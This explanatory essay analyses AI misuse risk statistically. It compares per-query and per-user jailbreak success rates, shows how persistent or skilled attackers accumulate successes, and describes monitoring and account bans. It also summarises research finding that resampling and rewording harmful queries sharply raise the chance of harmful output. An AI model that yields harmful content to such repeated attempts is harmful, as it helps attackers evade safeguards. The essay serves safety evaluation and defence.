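# When a few users make most of the harmful attempts: AI misuse risk per user and per query

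## What is counted: queries, accounts, users and actors

People misuse AI models to write malware, run frauds, spread propaganda and look for help with weapons. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse such requests. They also test this training before a release, often by sending the model a fixed list of harmful requests and publishing the share it refuses. If that share is 99.9%, how likely is it that someone will get a harmful request answered?

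The answer depends not only on the percentage but also on how many harmful queries are sent, who sends them, and how skilled those people are. A person who tries once has one chance in a thousand of succeeding. A person who makes a thousand independent tries, each with that same chance, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With ten thousand such tries, from any number of people, at least one success is almost certain. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Most of those billions are harmless, so the total does not show how many harmful attempts there are.

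### The units

A query is one message or request that someone sends to a model. An attempt is a query, or one short exchange, that seeks a harmful output. It succeeds when the model gives that output, whether or not anyone then comes to harm. An account is one registered identity on a provider's service. An actor is the person or organised group behind one or more accounts.

In the arithmetic below, "user" means a person, but a provider mostly sees accounts, and an account does not always correspond to one person. One account can serve many people, so OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page of guidance for companies that build products on its models, recommends that each company attach a stable "safety identifier" to every end user. OpenAI can then block one person without blocking the whole company. An account can also belong to a much larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*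 describes a single ChatGPT user whose activity exposed a covert influence operation that OpenAI estimates had at least hundreds of staff. That operation appears in the logs as one user, and it is one actor made up of hundreds of people.

The per-query rate is the share of attempts that succeed, whoever made them. The per-user rate is the share of users who succeed at least once in a stated period.

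### A population of 10,000

In this example with invented numbers, 10,000 people try to get something harmful out of a model over the course of a year. Of these, 9,990 try once, with a 0.1% chance of success. The other ten make 1,000 attempts each, and each of their attempts has a 2% chance because they have learned something along the way. The example treats all attempts as independent.

| Group | People | Attempts each | Chance per attempt | Total attempts | Expected successes | People who succeed at least once |
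|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time users | 9,990 | 1 | 0.1% | 9,990 | about 10 | about 10 |
| Persistent users | 10 | 1,000 | 2% | 10,000 | 200 | 10 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | | | 19,990 | about 210 | about 20 |

The per-query success rate is about 1.05% (210 successes in 19,990 attempts), and the per-user rate is about 0.2% (20 of 10,000 people). A persistent user's chance of failing a thousand times in a row is 0.98^1000, or about two in a billion, so in practice all ten succeed. For the same people in the same year, a developer could truthfully report that 1.05% of attempts, 0.2% of users or nearly 100% of persistent users succeeded.

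Even without the ten persistent users, the chance that at least one of the remaining 9,990 succeeds is still above 99.99%, because there are so many of them. The persistent users change how many successes there are and how they are distributed among users. Those ten people account for about 95% of all successes, roughly twenty each, while a one-time user who succeeds has exactly one.

Whether twenty is a lot depends on the harm. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay on how developers might manage models that people can still trick, assumes that a would-be bioterrorist needs at least hundreds of queries, possibly thousands, because the help would have to amount to many hours of expert advice. On that assumption, nobody in the example has made enough queries. The essay also mentions a rival view, that somewhere between 1 and 30 very good answers would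 be dangerous, and acknowledges that this might be a key point of disagreement. On the rival view, all ten persistent users may have what they need, and perhaps some of the one-time users do too.

The period matters as much as the unit. A persistent user who makes a thousand attempts over a year averages fewer than three a day. That user has only about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once on any single day, but is almost certain to do so over the year. The per-query rate is 2% over either period. A per-user rate therefore has no definite meaning unless the period is stated, because it rises for as long as people keep trying.

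The 2% success rate is the most important assumption, and it may be too high for any user of a well-defended model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which staff at an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to get working cyberattack code out of Fable 5.1. They did not get a complete working exploit from that model alone. At 2% per request, they would have had about 130 successes. The comparison is loose, because many of those requests were presumably steps in a longer exchange and not separate attempts, but it shows that persistence and skill do not guarantee success when the chance per attempt is close to zero.

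### Percentages with different denominators

Published figures have the same problem as the invented ones, and one document often uses several units. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 single harmful prompts in seven languages and found that 94.67% of the responses were harmless when testers used the programming interface with no added instructions. On the claude.ai website, where the company adds standing instructions, the share was 99.53%. The rate of harmful responses per query was therefore 5.33% through the programming interface and 0.47% on the website. Neither is the rate that a real attacker would face, because the company ran these tests without the extra monitoring it uses in production and graded strictly, counting some responses as failures because they included procedural detail even though they discouraged the user.

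Now change the unit from the prompt to the conversation. On child safety, the same model gave a harmless response to 99.90% of single harmful prompts through the programming interface. In longer conversations, where a simulated user steered towards the harmful goal over several turns, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 84%. Some of that gap comes from the tests themselves, which used different scenarios and different grading, and the 84% has a margin of six points either way. Still, a conversation contains many chances to slip, and a conversation is closer to what a determined person does. (On claude.ai the figure for conversations was 100%.)

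OpenAI similarly counts in more than one way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give an output its safeguards should have stopped. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. This is close to a per-user measure, except that it covers a fixed number of attempts instead of a period of time. A few paragraphs later, the card reports a score of 99.79% for malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other outside material, but this is an average over queries. Comparing the two results as "robustness" would mean comparing resistance to one persistent attacker with resistance to a typical attack.

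Even "query" can be ambiguous, since it can mean a text or a single sending of that text. The difference matters because models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a text once and answer it the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several small open models on 313 harmful queries, with no jailbreaks added. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when it responded once to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when it responded 10,000 times to each.

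The clearest example of real-user figures by both measures comes from outside misuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often people show signs of mental distress. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users. The share of users is therefore five to seven times the share of messages. In the example of 10,000 people, the share of attempts that succeed (1.05%) is instead higher than the share of users who succeed (0.2%), because the successes are concentrated among a few people who also make many attempts. There is no fixed ratio between the two kinds of figure, so converting one into the other requires knowing how the events are spread across people.

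The same caution applies to counts of accounts. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The number of people who attempted something harmful could be very different, because some actors hold several accounts and the bans cover breaches of the company's terms of service and its rules on supported regions as well as harmful use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the operation as its unit instead, and describes selected operations by threat actors over some months.

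### Volume, skill and harm

A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few members hold a large part of the total. Book sales are heavy-tailed, since a handful of titles can outsell thousands of others combined. The attempts in the example are too, since ten of the 10,000 people (0.1%) make half of them.

That is a tail in volume. People who talk about "a few dangerous users" often mean a tail in skill (a few people are much more likely to succeed on each attempt) or a tail in harm (a few successes would do far more damage than all the rest). The example combines volume with skill. If the ten persistent users made their thousand attempts each with only the ordinary 0.1% chance of success, each would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so about six of the ten would succeed, mostly once or twice each. If they had the 2% chance but made only one attempt each, probably none would succeed.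 Either tail alone produces far fewer successes than the 200 that the two produce together.

A provider that counts suspicious messages will tend to find persistent users and miss very skilled ones, who may need only a few attempts and may disguise them. Skill can also spread between users. Anthropic rates the severity of a jailbreak partly by how easily an attacker can obtain it and how many different tasks it works on. A universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every harmful request and that others can reuse, would let everyone who found it benefit from one person's skill, and the 9,990 one-time users would no longer be limited to 0.1%.

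Harm varies with what the person is trying to do. Redwood Research roughly estimates that keeping cybercrime damage below $100 million might only require stopping a model from answering more than 100,000 cybercrime queries, or about $1,000 of damage per query. For biological weapons, even hundreds of queries could be unacceptable. These are an essayist's estimates, not measurements, but the gap between the two cases is so wide that the exact values hardly matter. A per-query rate that combines both kinds of request weights a phishing email and a step towards a pathogen equally.

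The heaviest users aren't necessarily the ones attempting the most serious harm. Someone who requests spam text thousands of times, for example, accounts for many queries but little of the most serious harm. The effect of a successful attempt also depends on what the actor could have done without the AI system. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a system raises an actor's chance of causing harm, compared with not having it. In an influence operation that OpenAI uncovered, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The attempt counts as a failure in the per-query rate, although the refusal seems not to have prevented the harm.

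### Safeguards on the query and on the account

A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects misuse. Some safeguards act on a single query. The most familiar is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Providers also use classifiers, which are separate programs that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. For cyberattacks, Anthropic uses two in sequence. The first is a probe that takes little compute and reads the model's internal activity on all traffic. It passes anything that looks related to hacking to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older, less capable model.

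Other safeguards act on the account. The distribution of attempts starts to matter here, because these safeguards can use a person's earlier activity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists offline detection and threat disruption alongside refusals and classifiers. Under the scheme OpenAI describes for companies using GPT-5, repeated high-risk requests bring an error and a warning email. If they continue past a set time, usually seven days, the company loses access to the model. For cyber-capable models, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* provides for human review and warnings before OpenAI suspends an individual end user. But a company that has not given its users separate identifiers may lose access as a whole, so its harmless customers could be cut off because of one person's attempts.

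The user and query levels can also affect each other. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more broadly for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, so the model can answer a query from one account and refuse the same query from another. The per-query rate for a flagged user therefore depends on the flag as well as the query.

Two quantities describe how well monitoring works. The detection probability is the chance that one harmful attempt is flagged in a way that can lead to a ban. The false positive rate is the share of harmless queries, or of harmless users, that a monitor flags, and the choice of unit matters here too. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless queries, a harmless user who sends a thousand of them has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once, the same chance the attacker had of one success. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it counted sessions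 instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That could mean that nearly everyone triggers them occasionally, or that a small group of biologists and security researchers triggers them constantly.

Identity checks tie accounts to people. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the version with looser safeguards is available only to organisations that apply through a verification programme for cybersecurity or the life sciences. For a model with dangerous biological knowledge, Redwood Research would go further and ask each user for something like a passport, partly so that the police could find an offender and partly to make a second account hard to get. Without such a check, a ban removes the account but the actor can register again. OpenAI tells companies that build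 on its models to use their own controls to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

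## Probability theory: how concentrated attempts change the chance that someone succeeds

Suppose people make M attempts in total, each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and no attempt affects any other. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^M, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^M. The number of people does not appear in the formula, so the chance is the same whether 10,000 people try once each or one person tries 10,000 times.

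Jones and colleagues define the "aggregate risk" of a set of queries as one minus the product of their separate chances of failure, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Reassigning the queries to different people doesn't change this risk, even if the queries have different chances of success, as long as each query keeps its own chance.

Concentration can therefore make a success more likely only if at least one of these assumptions is false. Several are easy to reject, but concentration can raise or lower the chance of a success depending on which one fails.

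Even under the simple assumptions, concentration changes how many different people succeed. Someone who makes n attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. This probability rises more slowly as n grows, because a person's repeat successes don't increase the number of people who succeed. The table shows five ways to divide 10,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. In every row, the expected number of successes is 100, and at least one success is nearly certain.

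| People | Attempts each | Expected people with at least one success | Chance that someone gets five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 96 | 0.002% |
| 100 | 100 | 63 | 29% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | nearly 100% |

### When one success is not enough

The last column assumes that a user needs five successes to do harm, instead of one. One reason to require more than one is Redwood Research's guess that a would-be bioterrorist needs hundreds of useful answers. Five is arbitrary and much smaller, but even at five, how the attempts are divided among users largely determines whether anyone is likely to do harm.

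The 29% is calculated from the odds for one person who makes 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance of exactly j successes is C(100, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(100 − j), where C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose which j attempts succeed. Adding this up for j from 0 to 4 gives 99.66%, so the chance of five or more successes is 0.34%. With 100 such people, the chance that at least one of them succeeds five or more times is 1 − 0.9966^100, or about 29%.

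If 200 people make 50 attempts each, the chance that someone gets five successes is 2.9%. If 100 people make 100 attempts each, the total number of attempts is the same, but the chance is ten times as high. While successes are rare, a person's chance of getting five grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of attempts. Going from 50 attempts to 100 multiplies that chance by about 24, which more than offsets halving the number of people.

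The odds are the same for someone who needs five particular answers, as long as they get each answer before starting on the next and every attempt has the same 1% chance of success. But one actor must have all five successes. If a hundred strangers get one success each, none of them has enough. A hundred colleagues who pool their results count as one actor and belong in the bottom row. One person with a hundred accounts also belongs there, although a provider that counts by account would put that person in the row with 100 people.

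### Heavy users who are better at it

The second assumption to go is that everyone has the same p. If user i makes nᵢ attempts with chance pᵢ each, the expected number of successes is the sum of nᵢpᵢ, and the per-query rate is that sum divided by the total number of attempts. Dividing both by the number of users turns this into E[np]/E[n], where E means the average over users. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Hence

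per-query rate = E[p] + Cov(n, p)/E[n]

The earlier example of 10,000 people shows how much the second term can matter. Ten persistent users made half of all attempts, and each of their attempts was twenty times as likely to succeed as anyone else's. The average user's p is 0.10%, almost the same as a one-time user's, but the per-query rate is 1.05%. Nearly all of that rate comes from the covariance, because the few skilled people are also the ones who keep trying. Multiplying the number of attempts by the average user's p would predict 20 successes instead of 210.

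The same identity also appears in research on social networks. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (Lee and Jo, 2026) reviews work on why people's friends tend to have more friends than they do. Someone with many friends appears on many people's lists of friends, so an average over those lists counts that person many times. The effect extends to any trait correlated with having many friends, such as activity on a social network. Replacing friends with attempts and the trait with skill turns the paper's formula into the one above, written with a correlation coefficient.

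Lee and Jo also point out that the covariance can be negative instead. If the ten persistent users had only a 0.01% chance per attempt, the per-query rate would be 0.055%, about half the average user's chance. This could realistically happen. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes paid crowdworkers who tried to get harmful output from a model, some of whom produced attempts in bulk by changing a couple of words in a template. The paper explains that they had an incentive to do this, since they earned more by finishing more tasks in less time. Real attackers aren't paid per attempt, so the case for a negative covariance is weaker for them, but someone who automates thousands of crude attempts would produce similar data.

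Practice can create a positive covariance even among people who start out identical. Suppose a beginner has a 0.1% chance of success on the first attempt, and each failure raises the chance on the next attempt by 0.01 percentage points. If 100 beginners make one attempt each, the chance of at least one success is 9.5%. Concentrating all 100 attempts in one person raises it to 45%, because that person's chance per attempt climbs to about 1.1% by the last one.

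Do people who fail repeatedly improve like that? The best evidence comes from outside AI. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, followed three groups through repeated attempts: 139,091 scientists applying for grants from the US National Institutes of Health, 253,579 people involved in venture-backed startups, and 3,178 terrorist organisations. For the terrorist groups, an attack counted as a success if it killed someone. Within runs of failures that ended in a success, the last failed attempt was on average better than the first, as measured by the grant's review score, the size of the investment or the number of people wounded. (The difference for startups was weaker, with a p-value of 0.06.)

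If everyone had learned from earlier attempts, runs of failures would have been shorter than chance alone would produce, but they were longer. Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which each attempt has many components, and a person either makes a new version of a component or reuses the best of the last few. In the model, people who draw on enough of their past attempts keep improving, while those who draw on slightly too few lose their good versions and stagnate, however long they go on. In all three datasets, the number of people or groups who gave up without success was of the same order as the number who eventually succeeded, and both had failed about equally often. Unlike those who gave up, those who eventually succeeded had already improved by their second attempt and left shorter and shorter gaps between attempts.

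Yin and colleagues give some support to the idea that p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, rises with practice, though only for some of the people who persist. Counting attempts would not have shown which people were improving. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI misuse, since a grant application takes months and a query takes seconds.

### People who go on failing

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n also assumes that each failure leaves the next attempt's chance unchanged. This is true for one person whose p is fixed and known, but nobody knows a given person's p, and a long run of failures is evidence that it is low. If p varies between people but stays fixed for each person, using the average p in the formula therefore overstates the chance that one person succeeds over repeated attempts.

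Researchers usually model such differences with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(a − 1)(1 − p)^(b − 1), and its mean is a/(a + b). With a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the mean is 1%, as before, but the median is about 0.006%. Fewer than one person in five has a chance above 1%, and about one in 40 has a chance above 10%.

For a person picked at random from this population, the chance that the first attempt succeeds is 0.1/10, or 1%. If it fails, the chance for the second is 0.1/11, and if that fails too, the chance for the third is 0.1/12. After n failures, the chance is a/(a + b + n), so after 100 failures it is 0.1/110, or 0.09%. The chance falls even though each person's ability stays the same, because those with high chances have succeeded and dropped out of the group, leaving people whose chances were low from the start.

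Fertility researchers use the same model, with menstrual cycles as the attempts. *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction* (van Eekelen, Putter and colleagues, 2019) uses it to update a couple's chance of conceiving naturally after unsuccessful cycles. In one worked example in *Time to Pregnancy*, the chance of conceiving in the next cycle falls from 36.4% to 30.3% after one unsuccessful cycle. A doctor who kept using the original figure would overestimate the chance for couples who have not yet conceived.

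Multiplying the successive chances of failure gives the chance that all n attempts fail:

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

For a = 0.1, b = 9.9 and n = 100, the product is 78%, so the chance of at least one success is 22%, compared with 63% for a uniform 1% success rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same result using the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

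The product also shows how the chance that every attempt fails declines as the number of attempts, n, grows. Each factor is 1 − a/(a + b + j), where j is the number of earlier failures. When a is small, each factor is close to e^(−a/(a + b + j)), so the product is close to e raised to minus the sum of those fractions. The sum grows like a ln n, so the chance of continued failure declines like n^(−a), which is a power of n, whereas with a single fixed p it declines exponentially. With a = 0.1, ten times as many attempts reduce the chance of continued failure by about a fifth, and halving it takes about a thousand times as many.

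The table compares three populations that a test with one attempt per person could not tell apart.

| Attempts by one person | Everyone at 1% | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 91% | 37% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% |

The power law holds for any distribution of p whose density near zero is proportional to p^(a − 1), not only for the Beta distribution. After n attempts, nearly everyone whose p is well above 1/n has succeeded, and nearly everyone whose p is well below 1/n has not. The average chance that all n attempts fail is therefore roughly the share of people with p below 1/n, which is proportional to n^(−a). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) makes this precise by substituting z = np in the integral for the average failure. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in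 *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved the converse under mild conditions: if average failure declines as a power law, the density of p must follow a power law near zero. They wanted to explain why average failure followed a power law in experiments with repeated attempts, even though failure on each problem declined exponentially. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already used a Beta distribution to model such curves.

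The far end of the curve therefore depends on the people with the lowest chances of success, which are also the hardest to measure. A thousand failed attempts are too few to distinguish a chance of zero from one in 100,000, but a million attempts at one in 100,000 would produce about ten successes on average. If some people's chance is exactly zero, the share of people who have never succeeded levels off and cannot fall below that group's share of the population. Van Eekelen and colleagues allow for this by including a fraction of sterile couples. If nobody's chance is close to zero, the share who have never succeeded declines as a power law multiplied by an exponential, and the exponential eventually dominates, as Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) proved in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. For example, if everyone had at least a 0.1% chance per attempt, the chance of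 failing all of 10,000 attempts would be at most 0.005%.

### What the fixed chance belongs to

So far, each person has had a fixed chance of success, but Feng and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues fitted their distributions to differences between harmful requests. When the fixed chance belongs to the request instead, the algebra is the same but concentration has a different effect.

If p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, depends on the person, each new person has a different p. When p follows a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution across people, ten thousand people who try once each are almost certain to produce at least one success, while one person picked at random who tries 10,000 times has only a 50% chance. Concentration therefore makes a success less likely in this case. If p depends on the request instead, and everyone wants the same thing from the same model, all 10,000 attempts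 share one p. If that p is drawn from the same distribution, the chance of at least one success is 50% however many people make the attempts, so concentration has no effect.

The chance may also change when the developer releases a new model. In the extreme case where a person's p is drawn afresh with every release, someone who makes 100 attempts on each of ten models has a 91% chance of at least one success, compared with 37% for someone who makes all 1,000 attempts on one model. Real releases presumably fall between this case and one where p never changes, since a request that one model reliably refuses is likely to be hard to get past its successor too. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values describe a particular set of requests under a particular attack and are not constants, so extrapolating from one model to the next would need new data.

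The results so far concern the first success. Fixed differences between people have almost the opposite effect on the chance that someone gets five or more, because they concentrate successes in fewer people. Among 100 people with 100 attempts each, that chance rises from 29% when everyone has p = 1% to 99.9% when p follows a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution. A randomly chosen person is less likely to succeed at all, but the share of people who get five or more rises from 0.34% to about 7%. Among 1,000 people with ten attempts each, the chance that someone gets five or more rises from 0.002% to 51%. The differences lower this chance only when very few people make all the attempts. It falls to 93% for ten people and 39% for one, because those few may all have a low p.

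If harm takes several successes and skill varies a lot, 10,000 attempts are most dangerous when they are moderately concentrated. The group is then large enough to include someone highly skilled, and each person makes enough attempts for someone that skilled to succeed several times.

### How unequal the attempts could be

In the examples so far, everyone in a group makes the same number of attempts. The Pareto distribution is the usual model for heavy-tailed counts, where a few users make far more attempts than the rest. With a minimum of one attempt, the share of users who make more than x attempts is x^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail.

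If α is above 1, the most active fraction f of users makes a share f^(1 − 1/α) of all attempts. This follows because users with more than x attempts make a share x^(1 − α) of all attempts, and the most active fraction f are those with more than x = f^(−1/α) attempts.

*Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) shows that the 80/20 rule holds exactly when α is ln 5/ln 4, or about 1.16. At that value, the top 1% of users make about 53% of attempts, and the top 0.1% make 39%. These shares fall sharply as α rises. The top 1% make 22% of attempts at α = 1.5 and 10% at α = 2.

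The way attempts are distributed across users can greatly change the chance that someone succeeds repeatedly, even when the expected total number of successes stays the same. Suppose 1,000 users make attempts that each have a 1% chance of success, and the number of attempts per user follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1.16. The average is about 7 attempts per user, but half of the users make fewer than two. About 4% of users succeed at least once, and there is roughly a 60% chance that someone succeeds five times. If the attempts were spread evenly, about 7% of users would succeed at least once, but the chance that anyone succeeded five times would be around two in a million.

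Whether harmful attempts follow a Pareto distribution is an empirical question. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* lists estimates for many other quantities. Its exponent for telephone calls received corresponds to an α of 1.22, close to the 80/20 value. But it also lists very unequal quantities that do not follow a power law, such as the number of addresses in people's email address books. Attempts also have limits that a pure Pareto distribution lacks. Accounts have usage caps, people who don't use scripts have to stop to sleep, and detection may stop someone long before the millionth attempt. Such limits matter most for the heaviest users, who have the most influence on the results above.

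### Sampling users and sampling queries

If attempts per user follow a heavy-tailed distribution, a researcher who measures their concentration from a random sample of users will probably miss the users who make the most attempts. Among N users, the highest number of attempts is roughly the value x that a share 1/N of users exceed. Setting x^(−α) = 1/N gives x = N^(1/α). At α = 1.16, that is about 390 attempts among 1,000 users and about 149,000 among a million. The expected maximum is higher because the top user's count is occasionally extremely large. *Extreme bandits* (2026) gives it as N^(1/α) multiplied by Γ(1 − 1/α), a factor of nearly 7 here.

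In that population of a million, the 100 heaviest users make about 28% of all attempts. A random sample of 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of including none of them. In that case, the researcher would see a few busy users but underestimate how concentrated the attempts are.

Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, measured this bias by simulation. They used a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, in which the top 1%'s true share of the total is 66%. The average measured share was 41% in samples of 1,000, 54% in samples of 100,000, and still only 61% in samples of 100 million. They also proved that measuring concentration separately in parts of a population and averaging the results gives too low a figure on average. A provider that averaged the top 1%'s share across countries would therefore tend to underestimate concentration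 among its users as a whole. Because measured concentration also tends to rise with sample size, a growing service can seem to become more concentrated when nothing about its users has changed.

Sampling queries instead of users has the opposite bias, because someone who has made 1,000 attempts is 1,000 times as likely to turn up as someone who has made one. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) defines the size-biased version of a distribution by multiplying the probability of each value x by x and dividing by the mean. It proves that the size-biased version is at least as likely as the original to exceed any given value. With α = 1.16, the median user has made fewer than two attempts, but half of all attempts come from people who have made more than 76. A random sample of 1,000 attempts would include about 280 from the 100 heaviest users, almost all of whom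 the sample of users missed.

Both samples are valid, but a per-query rate requires a sample of queries and a per-user rate requires a sample of users. A researcher who has only a sample of queries can still recover the user average by weighting each query by 1/n, where n is the number of attempts its sender made. Finding n requires linking queries to the people who sent them. If one person spreads their attempts over fifty accounts, both samples will make attempts look less concentrated than they are.

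### Which way each assumption pushes

The table compares each change with the simple case in which every attempt has the same independent chance of success. The figures would be lower again if detection stopped heavy users partway through their attempts, and higher if people reused a jailbreak that someone else had found.

| Change to the simple case | Chance of at least one success by anyone | Chance that one actor gets several |
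|---|---|---|
| Fewer people make the same attempts | No change, though fewer different people succeed | Up, often steeply |
| Heavy users are more skilled than others | Up | Up |
| Heavy users are less skilled than others | Down | Down |
| People improve with practice | Up, and more so when attempts are concentrated | Up |
| Chances differ between people, stay fixed and are unrelated to volume | Down, and most when one person makes all the attempts | Up when many people make several attempts each, down when very few people make them all |
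| Everyone wants the same output, and its chance is fixed but unknown | Down, however many people try | Up or down, depending on how many attempts each person makes |
| Some people have no chance at all, and the average is unchanged | Down, and more attempts by one person cannot make success certain | Up or down, as with other fixed differences |

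## Experiments on repeated attempts and what they say about one persistent user

Only experiments can supply some of the facts needed for the formulas above, such as how much the chance of success differs between requests and whether people improve with practice. Most experiments so far are automated. Researchers send a model the same query thousands of times, or thousands of queries written by another model, because this is far cheaper than paying someone to try for a week. The results are fairly precise, but applying them to a persistent user requires further assumptions.

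### The same query, many times

The simplest experiment repeats a query without changing it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* did this 10,000 times for each of its 313 harmful queries. The large rise it found for Llama-3.1-8B was not unusual. Llama-3.2-1B, the least resistant of the five models, gave a harmful answer to 16.6% of the queries when it answered once, and to 99.5% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Repetition also changed how the models ranked. Llama-3.1-8B looked at least as safe as Qwen2.5-7B on single answers, but after 1,000 answers per query it had given harmful answers to more of the queries.

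For some queries, even 10,000 answers are too few to find a harmful one. The paper uses importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. The researchers alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is a thousand times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 answers, the method can estimate a chance of around one in 10,000.

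These experiments resample outputs, so they resemble one person who keeps pressing "regenerate" rather than many one-time users or someone who adapts. Most people would at least ask again in different words. In the paper, another model reworded 309 of the queries 25 times each, without trying to get round any safeguard, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Llama-3.1-8B, the chance was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the most effective rewording. Sending the original 10,000 times would give about a 0.13% chance of success, compared with at least 28% for sending each rewording once. That query is an extreme case (the most effective rewording of another one reached only 0.14%), but it shows that a success rate for one fixed text can greatly underestimate the success rate of a person who varies the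 text.

Feng and colleagues, whose Beta model appears above, used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that a model would answer within 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that ranking attacks by a single attempt can be misleading. Of two automated attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one that did worse on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. But their method treats the attempts as if an attacker had made them all in parallel, so it describes a script well but poorly describes a person who learns from earlier attempts.

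Halder and colleagues studied the shape of the curve at high numbers of attempts. The theorem of theirs described above gives the chance that all k attempts fail as roughly

C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

where C and ν are constants and μ, when small, is about the chance of success per attempt on the best-defended request. If μ is zero, only the power law remains.

Both shapes appeared in experiments. Without a jailbreak, the curves for small Llama and OLMo models followed a power law. With a jailbreak, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B bent towards the exponential form, while the curve for a stronger model, which the researchers call GPT-Turbo-4.5, still followed the power law. So a good jailbreak makes the chance of success rise much faster with repeated attempts on a weak model, but may not on a strong one. The result for the strong model offers only limited reassurance, because a very small μ has no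 visible effect until k approaches 1/μ. A curve that still follows a power law after a thousand attempts could turn exponential after a hundred thousand. The theorem would also apply to differences between people, but the experiments varied only the requests and the outputs.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer can test perhaps 1,000 queries before a release but wants to predict what will happen with 100,000. If the model refuses all 1,000, counting failures doesn't help. Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model produces a specified output in response. This gives more information from the same test, because two queries that the model refused may have chances of one in a hundred and one in a billion.

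Their forecast concerns the top of this distribution. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. It is a rough guide to the worst query among n. The method has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and note for each the share S of test queries that score at least as high.
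4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, by least squares. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
5. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Then convert back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families. For one of these, the Gumbel family, ln S declines in a straight line once the scores are high enough. The paper supports applying this family to elicitation probabilities with an analogy to how a model's errors shrink during training, not a proof, and then checks whether the forecasts work.

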